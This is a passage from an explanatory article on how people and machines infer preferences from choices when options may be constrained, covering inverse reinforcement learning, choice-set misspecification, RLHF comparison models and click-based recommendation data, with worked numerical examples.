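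The two explanations call for different remedies. Pointing out the missing truck should help a child who overlooked it, but not one who is already sure that girls like dolls. That child would need to see girls choose freely and often pick the truck.

### Why it might matter for inequality

Social constraints tend to last, and they usually make an option difficult rather than impossible. Children in the tall-shelf study did worst when a constraint had both features. Amemiya and colleagues therefore suggest that their results may help explain why people overlook barriers when they think about social inequality. For example, an observer who forgets the barriers between poor families and higher education may conclude that these families don't value it.

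Some invented numbers show how large the mistake could be. Suppose half the young people in each of two towns want to go to university, and nobody goes without wanting to. In the first town 90% of those who want to go are able to, and in the second only 40% are. So 45% of young people attend in the first town and 20% in the second. An observer who ignores the barriers will think that young people in the second town are less than half as interested, when they are equally interested. The observer will also misjudge individuals by assuming that those who stay at home didn't want to go, when about 9% of them did in the first town and 38% in the second.

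The experiment supports this argument only indirectly. "Stable over time" meant three stories in a row about different girls at different schools, which is much less exposure than growing up with the same barrier. The children were also judging toys, about which they had no political opinions or relatives' experience to draw on. Amemiya and colleagues call for tests with real social constraints, such as a child who joins a writing club because members of the science club bully her. They also cite their earlier work on how stories that emphasise persistence can lead adults as well as children to draw unjustified conclusions about people.

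### When the observer isn't sure

Cody's situation was simple because the experimenter explained it, but observers usually have to guess whether a person had a choice. An observer who doesn't know what the options were can't apply Lucas and colleagues' model directly and has to average over the sets of options the person might have had.

Consider the colleague who buys an orange soda every day. Suppose his machine offers orange soda and lemonade, but the lemonade button may be broken. He is thirsty enough to buy whatever he can get. If the button works, he buys orange 88% of the time if he prefers it and 50% of the time if he is indifferent. If the button is broken, he buys orange in either case. Let f be the probability that it is broken. The likelihood ratio for one orange soda is then

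[f + 0.88(1 − f)] / [f + 0.5(1 − f)]

If f is 50%, the ratio is 0.94/0.75, or about 1.25. An observer who began with even odds should then think there is a 56% chance that he prefers orange. She would have reached 64% if she had known that the button worked, and stayed at 50% if she had known that it was broken. It is therefore rational to infer something from a choice that may have been forced, and some adults who read an essay written on instruction may have been doing this.

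The last column of the table below gives the ratio for five orange sodas in a row when the button is either broken all week or working all week.

| Chance that the button is broken | Ratio, one soda | Chance that he prefers orange, from even odds | Ratio, five sodas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.76 | 64% | 17 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 62% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 56% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 51% | 1.06 |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 1 |

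A small doubt about the machine hardly affects the evidence from one purchase, but it greatly weakens the evidence from several. A 10% chance that the button is broken cuts the ratio for five sodas from 17 to 4.5. The sodas no longer count as separate evidence, because one broken button would explain them all. However many he buys, the ratio cannot exceed 1/f, where f is the chance that the button is broken, so the limit here is 10.

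More purchases can even weaken the evidence. If f is 50%, the ratio for 20 orange sodas and no lemonade is only about 1.08. Someone with a moderate preference for orange would probably have bought lemonade two or three times by then, so a perfect record suggests that he couldn't. The observer should now be about 96% sure that the button is broken. (If he might have a very strong preference for orange, she should be less sure of this, since he could have kept a perfect record without any help from the machine.)

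She can learn more by watching someone else use the machine. If another customer gets a lemonade during the week, she knows the button works, and the ratio for the five orange sodas returns to its full value of 17.

### Constraints that nobody can see

An unlikely result can be evidence of a hidden constraint. In *Inferring physical cause from statistical anomalies*, Denison and Attisano showed adults boxes that contained balls of different sizes in varying proportions. When someone shook the box, a few balls came out of a hidden exit. In two experiments, with 132 and 141 participants, adults generally judged the size of the exit from both the sizes of these balls and the contents of the box.

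Suppose 80% of the balls are large and the five that come out are all small. If the exit lets every ball through, this happens about once in 3,125 attempts. If only small balls fit, it always happens. The result is therefore 3,125 times as likely with a small exit. If 80% of the balls had been small, it would have been only about 3 times as likely. A single large ball coming out would have ruled out the small exit.

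This is very similar to what children saw when Squirrel took five discs from a box of mostly flowers, except that a box has no preferences that could explain the small balls. Squirrel's choice could be explained by either a preference or a constraint, because he would also have taken five discs if a rule allowed him to take only discs.

Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that Squirrel prefers discs by two units, and a 10% chance that someone has told him to take only discs. She treats every toy in the box as a separate option, as Lucas and colleagues did. The table shows what she should believe after he takes five discs.

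| Discs in the box | Chance that he likes discs, if she rules out an instruction | Chance that he likes discs, if she allows for one | Chance that he was following an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 38 | 94% | 82% | 28% |
| 7 of 38 | 99.8% | 65% | 70% |

Once the observer allows for the possibility that Squirrel was instructed to take discs, the less probable draw is weaker evidence that he likes them. A Squirrel with a two-unit liking for discs would take five in a row from the box with seven discs only about 10% of the time, while an instructed Squirrel always would. With a six-unit liking, he too would nearly always take discs, and the probability that he likes them would be about 90% for either box. Scarcity therefore helps an observer detect a strong preference more than a moderate one, and it helps less when she has reason to suspect an instruction.

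To tell the two explanations apart, she needs to see what happens when the person or the situation changes. Squirrel's preference should also show at another box, whereas a rule about this box should affect anyone who uses it. In 2015, psychologists reported how 110 Chinese four- and six-year-olds explained a person's actions after seeing evidence of this kind, and compared them with American children from an earlier study. Children in both countries took account of evidence that pointed to the person, but only the American children took account of evidence that pointed to the situation. One might have expected the reverse, because Western adults have been found to favour personal explanations. American six-year-olds did give more personal explanations than American four-year-olds, while Chinese children of the two ages answered alike.

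## Machines that infer values from actions, and the options they assume, 2016 to 2026

A child who watches someone pick up a toy can usually see what else was there. The records of people's choices that a machine learns from often don't include the other options, so the machine's designer has to specify which options those people had.

In reward inference, a machine estimates what a person values from how that person behaves. Engineers use it when they can't write those values down. For example, nobody knows exactly what score a robot should get for each way of scrambling an egg, but people can show the robot how they scramble one. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. The inverse method starts from someone's actions and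 infers the reward they seem to be pursuing.

### The same model in a machine

Most of these systems assume that a person takes roughly the best option from some set C. They use the Luce choice rule, as Lucas and colleagues did for Squirrel's discs, and add a number β for how reliably the person picks the best option. If θ stands for what the person values and r(c) for how much option c is worth to someone with those values, the probability of choosing c is

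P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / [sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every option c′ in C]

When β is 1, this is the original rule, and when β is 0, the person chooses at random. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from the choice, as the model of children does.

Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and engineers arrived at this formula separately. Both groups extend it to choices with later consequences by adding an action's immediate reward to the future rewards it makes possible. For example, a driver may turn into an ugly side street because it leads home. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

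The choice set appears only in the denominator. If C contains only c, the fraction equals 1 whatever the person values, so the choice is no evidence of their values. Adding other options to C makes the same choice count as evidence, whether or not the person had those options. The designer decides what C contains. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, each step of a demonstration counts as a choice among all the actions in a fixed list.

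### Ten meals

Suppose a hospital canteen sells only lentil soup at night, and a night porter buys it ten times. The sales records list what he bought but not what was available. A designer who has seen the canteen at lunchtime assumes that the porter always had one alternative.

The system compares two possibilities, that he values soup two units above the alternative and that he is indifferent. It calculates that each purchase is 1.76 times as likely if he prefers soup, so ten purchases are about 288 times as likely. Starting from even odds, it puts the probability that he prefers soup at 99.7%. The correct likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability should stay at 50%, because he never had the chance to express a preference.

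The error grows with more data, and after 20 purchases the odds are about 83,000 to 1. It also grows as more imaginary dishes are added to the assumed menu. With two alternatives on that menu, the odds after ten purchases are about 5,400 to 1.

As with the orange sodas, a very strong preference would explain the perfect record as well as a missing alternative would. A system that never considers missing alternatives would conclude that the porter strongly prefers soup, and might keep ordering it for him after he moves to the day shift.

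### Which wrong assumptions do harm?

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) introduced this problem to research on reward inference. Economists already knew of it, and *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) traces economic research on unobserved choice sets back to a 1977 paper by Charles Manski.

Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all he notices. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes he compared the two will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

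They sorted such errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the best of all the options, real and imagined, was open to the person (A) or existed only in the robot's assumed set (B). The number shows whether the assumed set left out real options (1), included imaginary ones (2), or did both (3). There is no class B1, because a set that only leaves out options contains no imaginary ones. They excluded cases in which the person does something the robot had assumed impossible, since the robot can detect those and fall back on safe behaviour.

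To compare the classes, they simulated a person who demonstrates a path across a grid containing patches of lava. The robot was given the value of reaching the goal but had to infer how the person felt about lava and extra steps. It did this twice, once assuming the person's real options and once assuming the wrong ones, and planned a path from each inference. Regret is how much worse the second path was by the person's true values. They did 24 runs for each class.

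| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Wrong in both directions | about 0 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Wrong in both directions | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors in classes A1 and A2 average to zero if the real and assumed sets are equally likely to be the other way round. When the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the two turns a loss into an equal gain. In practice, the two arrangements may not be equally likely. A designer who tends to forget about constraints will keep making the same kind of error, and those errors will not cancel.

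In the B classes, the person settles for something worse and the robot treats it as a free choice. The results are worst when the person's choice is the least attractive option in the robot's set. In one example, the person had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set included that path and shorter ones that crossed less lava, so it inferred that the person liked long walks and lava, when the person actually wanted to avoid both.

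The example shows that class B3 can be disastrous, but the averages are weaker evidence of how often this happens. The median regret was zero in every class, and a single run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the B3 average.

Freedman and colleagues also found that a robot that assumed too many options tended to be less certain than it should have been. This is hard to reconcile with the canteen example, where imagining a second dish makes the system far too certain about soup. The direction of the effect is surprising because rejecting more options is usually stronger evidence of a preference, and they do not explain it.

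They also tested a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. This ruled out a path that avoided the lava, so the person demonstrated a long path that crossed it. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the better path, and its regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, and the person had at least two options of different value, the one they took was better than at least one other, so it can't be the worst in the robot's set. But the advice is wrong for people who had only one option, because this reasoning doesn't apply to them. The porter's soup may be worse than every other dish on the assumed menu, and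 a longer menu strengthens the false conclusion that he prefers it.

### Choosers who make mistakes

A person may not choose the option they value most. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that treating all such lapses as random noise leads to wrong conclusions. If a woman smokes every day but wishes she could quit, a system may predict her behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what she values.

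They built a model that estimates someone's preferences together with their false beliefs and their bias toward immediate rewards. It represents this bias with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means a stronger bias.

Suppose k is 1, so a reward's current value is its full value divided by one plus the number of steps to it. A woman values lunch at a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut at 6. The donut shop is four steps away, and the café is two steps past it. When she sets out, the café is worth 10/7 to her, or about 1.4, and the donut 6/5, or 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café only 10/3, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route that avoided the shop. An observer could learn from that detour that she prefers the café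 and that donuts tempt her.

In one test of the model, a character ate donuts on two days out of three and took the long way to the café on the third. The model assigned a 59% probability to the character preferring the café. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, 54% said that the character preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that people reason as the model does, but it counts against the idea that people assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often.

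The model also allows for people who are wrong about their options. In another version, the long route passed a noodle shop that was closed. The character might have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. People who weren't told what the character knew explained the choice by false beliefs more often than by temptation. An observer who listed only the places that were open could miss what the character wanted most.

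A model that allows for more kinds of mistake also depends more on the designer's assumptions about them. The 59% figure rises if the designer starts by assuming that careless choices are less likely. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the opposite danger, which is assuming no mistakes at all. If a designer assumes that a driver always drives as well as possible, fewer sets of values fit the driver's behaviour and the estimate looks more precise. But if the driver isn't that good, the assumption adds an error that the designer cannot see.

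People may also get better at choosing while the system observes them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a chooser who starts out choosing badly and improves. They prove that certain methods have guarantees in this situation and that in some cases no guarantee is possible.

Using a language model as the observer would not necessarily avoid these problems. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) conclude that the models' implicit picture of decision-making matches how rationally people expect others to act, not how people really act. Newer models may differ from the ones they tested.

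### Why difficult decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that preferences can be easier to infer when the person choosing doesn't know how things will turn out. They analyse inverse decision theory, which uses a series of yes-or-no decisions to infer how someone weighs two kinds of mistake.

The main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the average loss is (1 − q)c from treating the patient and q(1 − c) from not treating. The first is lower whenever q is greater than c, so the doctor starts to treat people when the probability reaches c.

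Suppose a doctor treats a patient with a 12% chance of a heart attack but not one with an 8% chance. Her threshold lies between the two, so she considers a missed heart attack between about 7 and 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If tests always gave a certain answer, every doctor would treat everyone who was having a heart attack and nobody else, so their decisions would reveal nothing about how they weighed the two mistakes. A choice can therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 even when the person was free to do something else.

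If half as many patients have probabilities close to the threshold, the observer needs about twice as many decisions for the same precision. Halving the acceptable error also doubles the number of decisions needed.

These results assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and, in the simplest version, that the doctor uses them correctly. Suppose she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad, which implies a threshold of 10%, but she doubles every small risk when estimating it. She will treat patients whose real risk is 5%, and the observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can still recover the preferences of a person who ignores some of the evidence, provided the observer knows what that person ignores or the possibilities meet certain mathematical conditions.

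The doctor's uncertainty about her patients helps here, but the evidence is weaker, as usual, if the observer doesn't know whether she had a bed free for another patient.

### Choosing whom to copy

Researchers have also used the model of children's inferences to study how adults learn from one another. In *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Max Taylor-Davies, Neil Bramley and Christopher Lucas propose that people estimate what others value from their choices, then copy those whose values are closest to their own.

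In the first of three experiments, 150 adults played a game in which one colour of gem earned them more points than another. They watched two computer-controlled characters, one of which always took yellow gems and the other purple. The participants then chose between two paths. They couldn't see which gem each path led to, but they saw which path each character took. Participants followed the character that shared their preference 87.5% of the time.

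The second experiment, with another 150 adults, tested whether people could extend this to strangers. The characters belonged to a reddish group and a bluish group with different tastes. When the difference affected participants' scores, those without a group colour followed a stranger from the group that shared their taste 79% of the time. Participants who wore the other group's colour still did so 69% of the time, so they weren't just copying characters that looked like them. When the groups differed only in tastes that were irrelevant to the participants, they favoured neither group.

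In the third experiment, 60 adults shared one group's taste in colours and the other's taste in shapes. They followed the appropriate group for each kind of decision between 61% and 76% of the time. This suggests that they had learned what each group liked and were not just following the group they had agreed with more often.

The experimenters assigned the participants' tastes, and tastes in real groups are less orderly. The characters also chose freely when they revealed their preferences. If a whole group faces the same constraint, reasoning about groups can extend the error in the canteen example to new members. A system that observes every night porter buying soup may infer that night porters like soup, and apply this to a new porter who hasn't bought anything yet.

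### Inferring the options, or asking about them

One remedy is to estimate the choice set along with the preferences. *Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment* (2025) describes how economists have done this for shoppers, for example by using advertising to estimate which products each person knew about. Many of these methods need records of each person's choices over time. Choice sets also differ because shops run out of stock, and sales records may not show this.

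*Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) points out that treating the set of options a person considered as unknown means accounting for every possible subset of the options, which is more than a million subsets for 20 dishes. Economists can make weaker assumptions, such as a minimum number of options, but then they usually get a range of possible preferences rather than a single estimate.

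The paper favours a less demanding approach, which uses past choices to decide which options to include. This would work for the porter. If he and the other night staff have only ever bought soup, the set contains only soup, and the system correctly learns nothing about his tastes. But the approach would also leave out a dish that was always on sale but everyone disliked, so the system would miss evidence that they preferred soup to that dish.

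A designer can also have the system average over several possible sets of options, as in the example of the broken soda button. If the system allows a 10% chance that soup was the only dish every night, the ratio for ten purchases falls from 288 to 3.5. But the system then learns much less from people who did have a choice, unless it also has records of nights when someone bought another dish.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that when a choice looks implausible, a robot could ask the person whether it has assumed the right set of options. The system would learn more about the porter's ten purchases by asking once what else was on sale than by observing ten more purchases.

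Researchers have mostly studied questions about preferences, though. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee from the demonstrations of someone who pays little attention to how close it gets to people. Their method detects which aspects of the task the demonstrations left unclear. The robot then shows the person two movements that differ in those aspects and asks which is better. The choice set is also known, because the robot selected both options. Comparisons between language models' answers have the same advantage.

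In simulations, the method earned an average of 13% more reward than standard questioning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions and telling people what to focus on each improved the result, and doing both improved it most. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the robot's arm, but Merker and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload.

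Targeted questions also have drawbacks. If the robot misjudges which aspects are unclear, it discards good information from the demonstrations and needs extra answers to recover it. Because the questions direct people's attention to one aspect, their answers reveal little about how it trades off against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the aspect the robot had named, and another preferred to decide how to balance all the aspects.

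*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) instead presents a system that describes in plain language the preferences it has inferred and lets people edit them. This helps when options differ in several ways at once, like the boxed lunch with both an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. The porter could also correct the claim that he loved lentil soup. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, these edits improved predictions of choices the system had not been given.

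Asking people what they prefer always takes their time, and it is impossible when a system has only old records. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may find hypothetical comparisons hard to judge, so their answers can differ from what they would do in the real situation.

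## Comparisons and clicks as evidence of values, 2022 to 2026

Companies that build chatbots also learn what people value by asking them to compare options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a human rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher.

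### Picking the better of two answers

To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Luce choice rule for two options. Each answer's score is its utility in the model. They then find the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. For example, if raters pick A over B 88% of the time, A's score should be two units higher than B's.

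The probability of a pick depends only on the difference between the scores. Raters will pick the better answer 88% of the time whether the two are worth 5 and 3 units or −3 and −5. As with the electric shocks, a pick may therefore show only which answer is less bad.

A rater's choice also doesn't show why they made it. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that two answers can differ in thousands of ways, so the reason is much harder to identify than it was for the boxed lunch with both an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. They find that language models can usually give a reasonable explanation of an observed choice. That may narrow down the possible reasons, although a reasonable explanation can still be wrong.

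Developers can learn more by letting raters reject both answers. If "neither" has a utility of zero and raters follow the Luce rule, they will choose "neither" about 95% of the time when the answers are worth −3 and −5, but only 0.6% of the time when they are worth 5 and 3. A "neither" is about 160 times as likely for the bad pair as for the good pair. However, it reveals little about which answer is worse. Raters may also differ in how good an answer has to be before they accept it.

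A tie is weak evidence that two answers are close in value. In one simple extension of the Bradley-Terry model, raters call a tie 33% of the time when the answers are equally good, 24% when they are two units apart and 12% when they are four units apart. The tied answers could both be excellent or both be terrible. Without a tie option, an indifferent rater has to pick one at random, and that pick is recorded the same way as a real preference.

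### Information before and after a pick

A developer deciding which answers to compare needs to know how much a pick is likely to reveal, before seeing what the rater picks. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the better answer. The expected pick pulls the estimated difference between the scores up with a strength of 1 − p, and the surprising pick pulls it down with a strength of p. The Fisher information is the average of the squares of these two pulls:

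p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The information a comparison gives about the difference between two answers is highest, at 0.25, when the rater is equally likely to pick either one. At odds of 99 to 1 it is only 0.0099, so the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons to estimate the difference equally precisely. The surprising pick has 99 times as much effect on the estimate as the expected one, but it occurs only once in 100 comparisons. Laidlaw and Russell found something similar with doctors, whose preferences showed mainly in decisions that could have gone either way.

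A surprising pick may also be a slip. The last column of the table shows the expected information if raters press the wrong button 1% of the time and the developer allows for this.

| Chance of preferring the better answer | Difference in utility | Expected information, no slips | Expected information, 1% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0049 |

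Slips hardly matter for the closest comparison, but they halve the information from the most lopsided one, where half of all surprising picks are slips. The most extreme candy choices had the same weakness, because carelessness could also explain them.

Fisher information does not account for what the developer already knows. Comparing an answer with an exact copy of itself has the highest possible value, 0.25, even though the developer can tell without asking a rater that the two are equally good.

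### Copies among the answers

Near-copies are common in this kind of data because language models often write several versions of the same answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) warned in *RLHF and IIA* that the usual reward models handle near-copies badly because the models rely on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption behind the red-bus problem. They conclude that this flaw does little harm when raters compare two answers and developers train the reward model in the usual way, but that it can do a lot of harm when raters choose from a longer list. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. If the list has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, people who like the popular kind split their picks, and the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40%. The reward model then gives the less popular kind a higher score.

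Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to want a concise answer 30% of the time and to want to learn more 70% of the time. The researchers built two training sets of 800 lists each. Each list in the first set had one answer from each model, while each list in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

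The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets. The reward model trained on pairs predicted picks between new pairs of answers correctly about 70% of the time, but the one trained on lists of four did worse than chance. It tended to give the GPT-3.5 answers higher scores. The arithmetic explains why, because three similar answers sharing 70% of the picks get about 23% each, which is less than the 30% for the single short answer. (The paper illustrates the effect with a rater who picks the concise answer two times in five from a pair, and says the assumption would raise this to two in three with three informative rivals. This looks like a slip, because the assumption would lower it to two in 11.)

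The mistake gets worse as the language model improves. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and the language model writes that kind 80% of the time, lists of four answers are enough to make the reward model score the other kind higher.

Xu and colleagues suggest breaking each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. In their experiment, the simplest version would not help. Each pick of the short answer would count as three wins over informative answers, while each pick of an informative answer would count as only one win over the short one. With 30% of picks going to the short answer and 70% to informative ones, the short answer would win 90 of every 160 such pairs.

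Some other training methods go wrong even with pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, aims to make a language model write each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose there are 10 ways to write the kind of answer that 60% of people prefer and 100 ways to write the other kind. In a simplified calculation by Xu and colleagues, the trained model would write the preferred kind only 13% of the time. They expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

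### Copies in pairwise comparisons

Even with pairwise comparisons, adding a near-copy of an answer can affect the scores that the standard method produces. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer makes only an arbitrarily small change to every score. They prove that the standard way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model is not robust in this sense when raters disagree.

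Their proof uses three answers and three groups of raters. The largest group, 40% of raters, prefers A to B and B to C. Another 30% prefer C to A and A to B, and the last 30% prefer B to C and C to A. Overall, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. The standard method ranks each answer by its average win rate against every answer in the data, including itself, which counts as 50%. The table shows the effect of adding an exact copy of C.

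| Answer | Average win rate before the copy | Average win rate after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 51% |
| B | 50% | 53% |
| C | 47% | 48% |

B moves into first place although nobody's opinion of any answer has changed. B does well against C, while A does not, so adding a second C helps B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. A language model trained on two options nearly always produced the one that most people preferred, but when the data included a third option, it nearly always produced the other of the original two.

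If all the comparisons come from one person who follows the Bradley-Terry model, the standard method finds the right scores for that person's preferences once there are enough comparisons, even if some answers are copies of others. When people disagree, copies distort the compromise between them by giving some comparisons more weight than others.

To correct for near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. An answer and its near-copy then split roughly the weight that the original had alone. They prove that this method is robust to near-copies, provided raters value similar answers similarly.

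They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three groups of raters with different interests. A second dataset added descriptions of restaurants, which nearly duplicated those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Adding the restaurant descriptions moved art ahead of romance as the highest-scoring topic under the standard method, but hardly changed the scores under the weighted method.

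This shows that copies can matter but doesn't establish how often they do. The researchers chose groups of raters with the same pattern of disagreement as in their proof, and they acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide neatly into topics. Their theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas in practice raters may see each answer only once. The weights depend on which answers count as possible and how one measures the distance between them, though a second definition of the possible answers gave similar results.

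The raters in both teams' experiments were language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choice follows the Luce rule exactly for any one list of options. But adding a third option that is plainly worse than one of the original two often changes the odds between those two. The rule can therefore hold within each list even when the utilities change from one list to the next.

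### When the system chooses the menu

Website operators also learn about people's preferences from what they click and buy. Unlike a rater who must pick one of two answers, a visitor can usually choose nothing, so a click is some evidence that the visitor prefers the item to nothing. A purchase is stronger evidence because it costs money. But the operators choose what each visitor sees, often based on earlier clicks.

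Suppose a film service shows a viewer 900 thrillers and 100 documentaries over a year, and she clicks on 45 thrillers and 10 documentaries. Thrillers account for 82% of her clicks, but she was twice as likely to click on a documentary she was shown (10%) as on a thriller (5%).

A service that counts only clicks may never discover this. Imagine that it first shows 60% thrillers to someone who likes both kinds equally, then divides each month's films according to the previous month's clicks. About 60% of his clicks will be on thrillers, so he will keep seeing about 60% thrillers. His clicks will seem to show a preference for thrillers that he doesn't have.

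The simplest correction is to record everything the service showed and divide clicks by showings. A more complete correction puts the items on each menu into the denominator of the Luce rule. It then doesn't matter that the service chose the menus, unless it used information about the viewer that the observer lacks. For example, if the service showed children's films because the viewer had just searched for a birthday present, an observer who doesn't know about the search may conclude that she likes cartoons.

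The screen may also show films that the viewer never notices, like the cheaper peanuts on the shelf in Freedman and colleagues' example. Engineers often estimate how likely people are to notice each position on the screen, then divide the click rate there by that probability, a method called inverse propensity weighting. Suppose viewers notice the first position 80% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time. If 8% of them click on the film in first position and 4% click on the film in tenth, the corrected rates are 10% and 20%, so the film in tenth position is more attractive even though it got half as many clicks.

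A service can estimate how likely viewers are to notice a film in each position by moving films between positions at random and seeing how the clicks change. Randomly changing which films are on the menu also shows how people respond to films that the service would normally leave out. Weighting clicks by the inverse of the probability of being noticed is unreliable for films that few people notice. Each click on a film with a 1% chance of being noticed gets a weight of 100, so a single accidental click can badly distort the estimate of how much viewers like it. No weighting can help with a film that the service never shows, because the lack of clicks is not evidence about whether viewers would choose it.

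### How long a decision takes

Procaccia and colleagues prove that when raters differ, no method can always recover their average utilities from pairwise picks, no matter how many picks it has. In one population, everyone mildly prefers B to A and picks B two thirds of the time. In another, half the raters love B and almost always pick it, while the other half mildly prefer A and pick B one third of the time. B gets two thirds of the picks in both populations, but its advantage in average utility is much greater in the second.

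Asking each rater the same question several times would separate the two populations. Response times might do so with fewer questions, since faster decisions suggest stronger preferences. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. The model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry, but it also predicts how long the decision takes. If d is the difference in utility, the average decision time as a share of the time for two equal options is

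(2/d) × (e^d − 1) / (e^d + 1)

When two options differ by 4.6 units, the chooser has a 99% chance of picking the better one and takes 43% as long as when the options are equal. When they differ by 9.2 units, the chance rises to 99.99% and the time falls to 22%. An observer would need hundreds of picks to tell these two preferences apart by choices alone, but the second decision takes about half as long as the first. Response times can therefore help most when choices reveal little about the strength of a preference.

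*It's not all about choices*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 46 participants watched other people decide how to divide money between themselves and someone else. The experimenters showed or hid the choices, and separately showed or hid how long each decision took. When participants saw the choices, they learned the deciders' preferences almost as well as possible. They could also learn the preferences from the times alone, but much less well than was possible.

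A rater's response time is harder to interpret than this experiment might suggest. Long answers take longer to read, and a rater may stop to answer the phone or rush to finish. An observer would need to adjust for answer length and each rater's usual speed.

### Language models as observers

A language model can also read about someone's choice and judge what that person likes. Liu and colleagues gave several models the 47 choices that Jern's students had ranked. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. Across the language models, the correlation with the predictions of rational models ranged from 0.20 for a small model answering directly to 0.95 for GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

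The 47 choices include some with only one bag and some with X in every bag, and GPT-4o probably gave these little weight. But a high correlation across all 47 could hide mistakes about a few of them. The cards also show the options so plainly that an observer can hardly overlook a constraint.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested constraints more directly. GPT-4o read about someone who could see an open Chinese restaurant but walked on until a Japanese restaurant came into view, then went back and ate Chinese food. In one version the Japanese restaurant was closed, so the person probably liked Japanese food best and settled for Chinese. In the other it was open, which makes the walk hard to explain by any strong preference.

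The model had to divide probability among 20 possible descriptions of the person's tastes. The table shows the average probability, over ten runs, that it gave to the ranking Japanese first, Chinese second and Mexican third. An even division would give each description 5%.

| How GPT-4o made the inference | Japanese restaurant closed | Japanese restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 1.2% | 1.9% |
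| With Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 0.3% |

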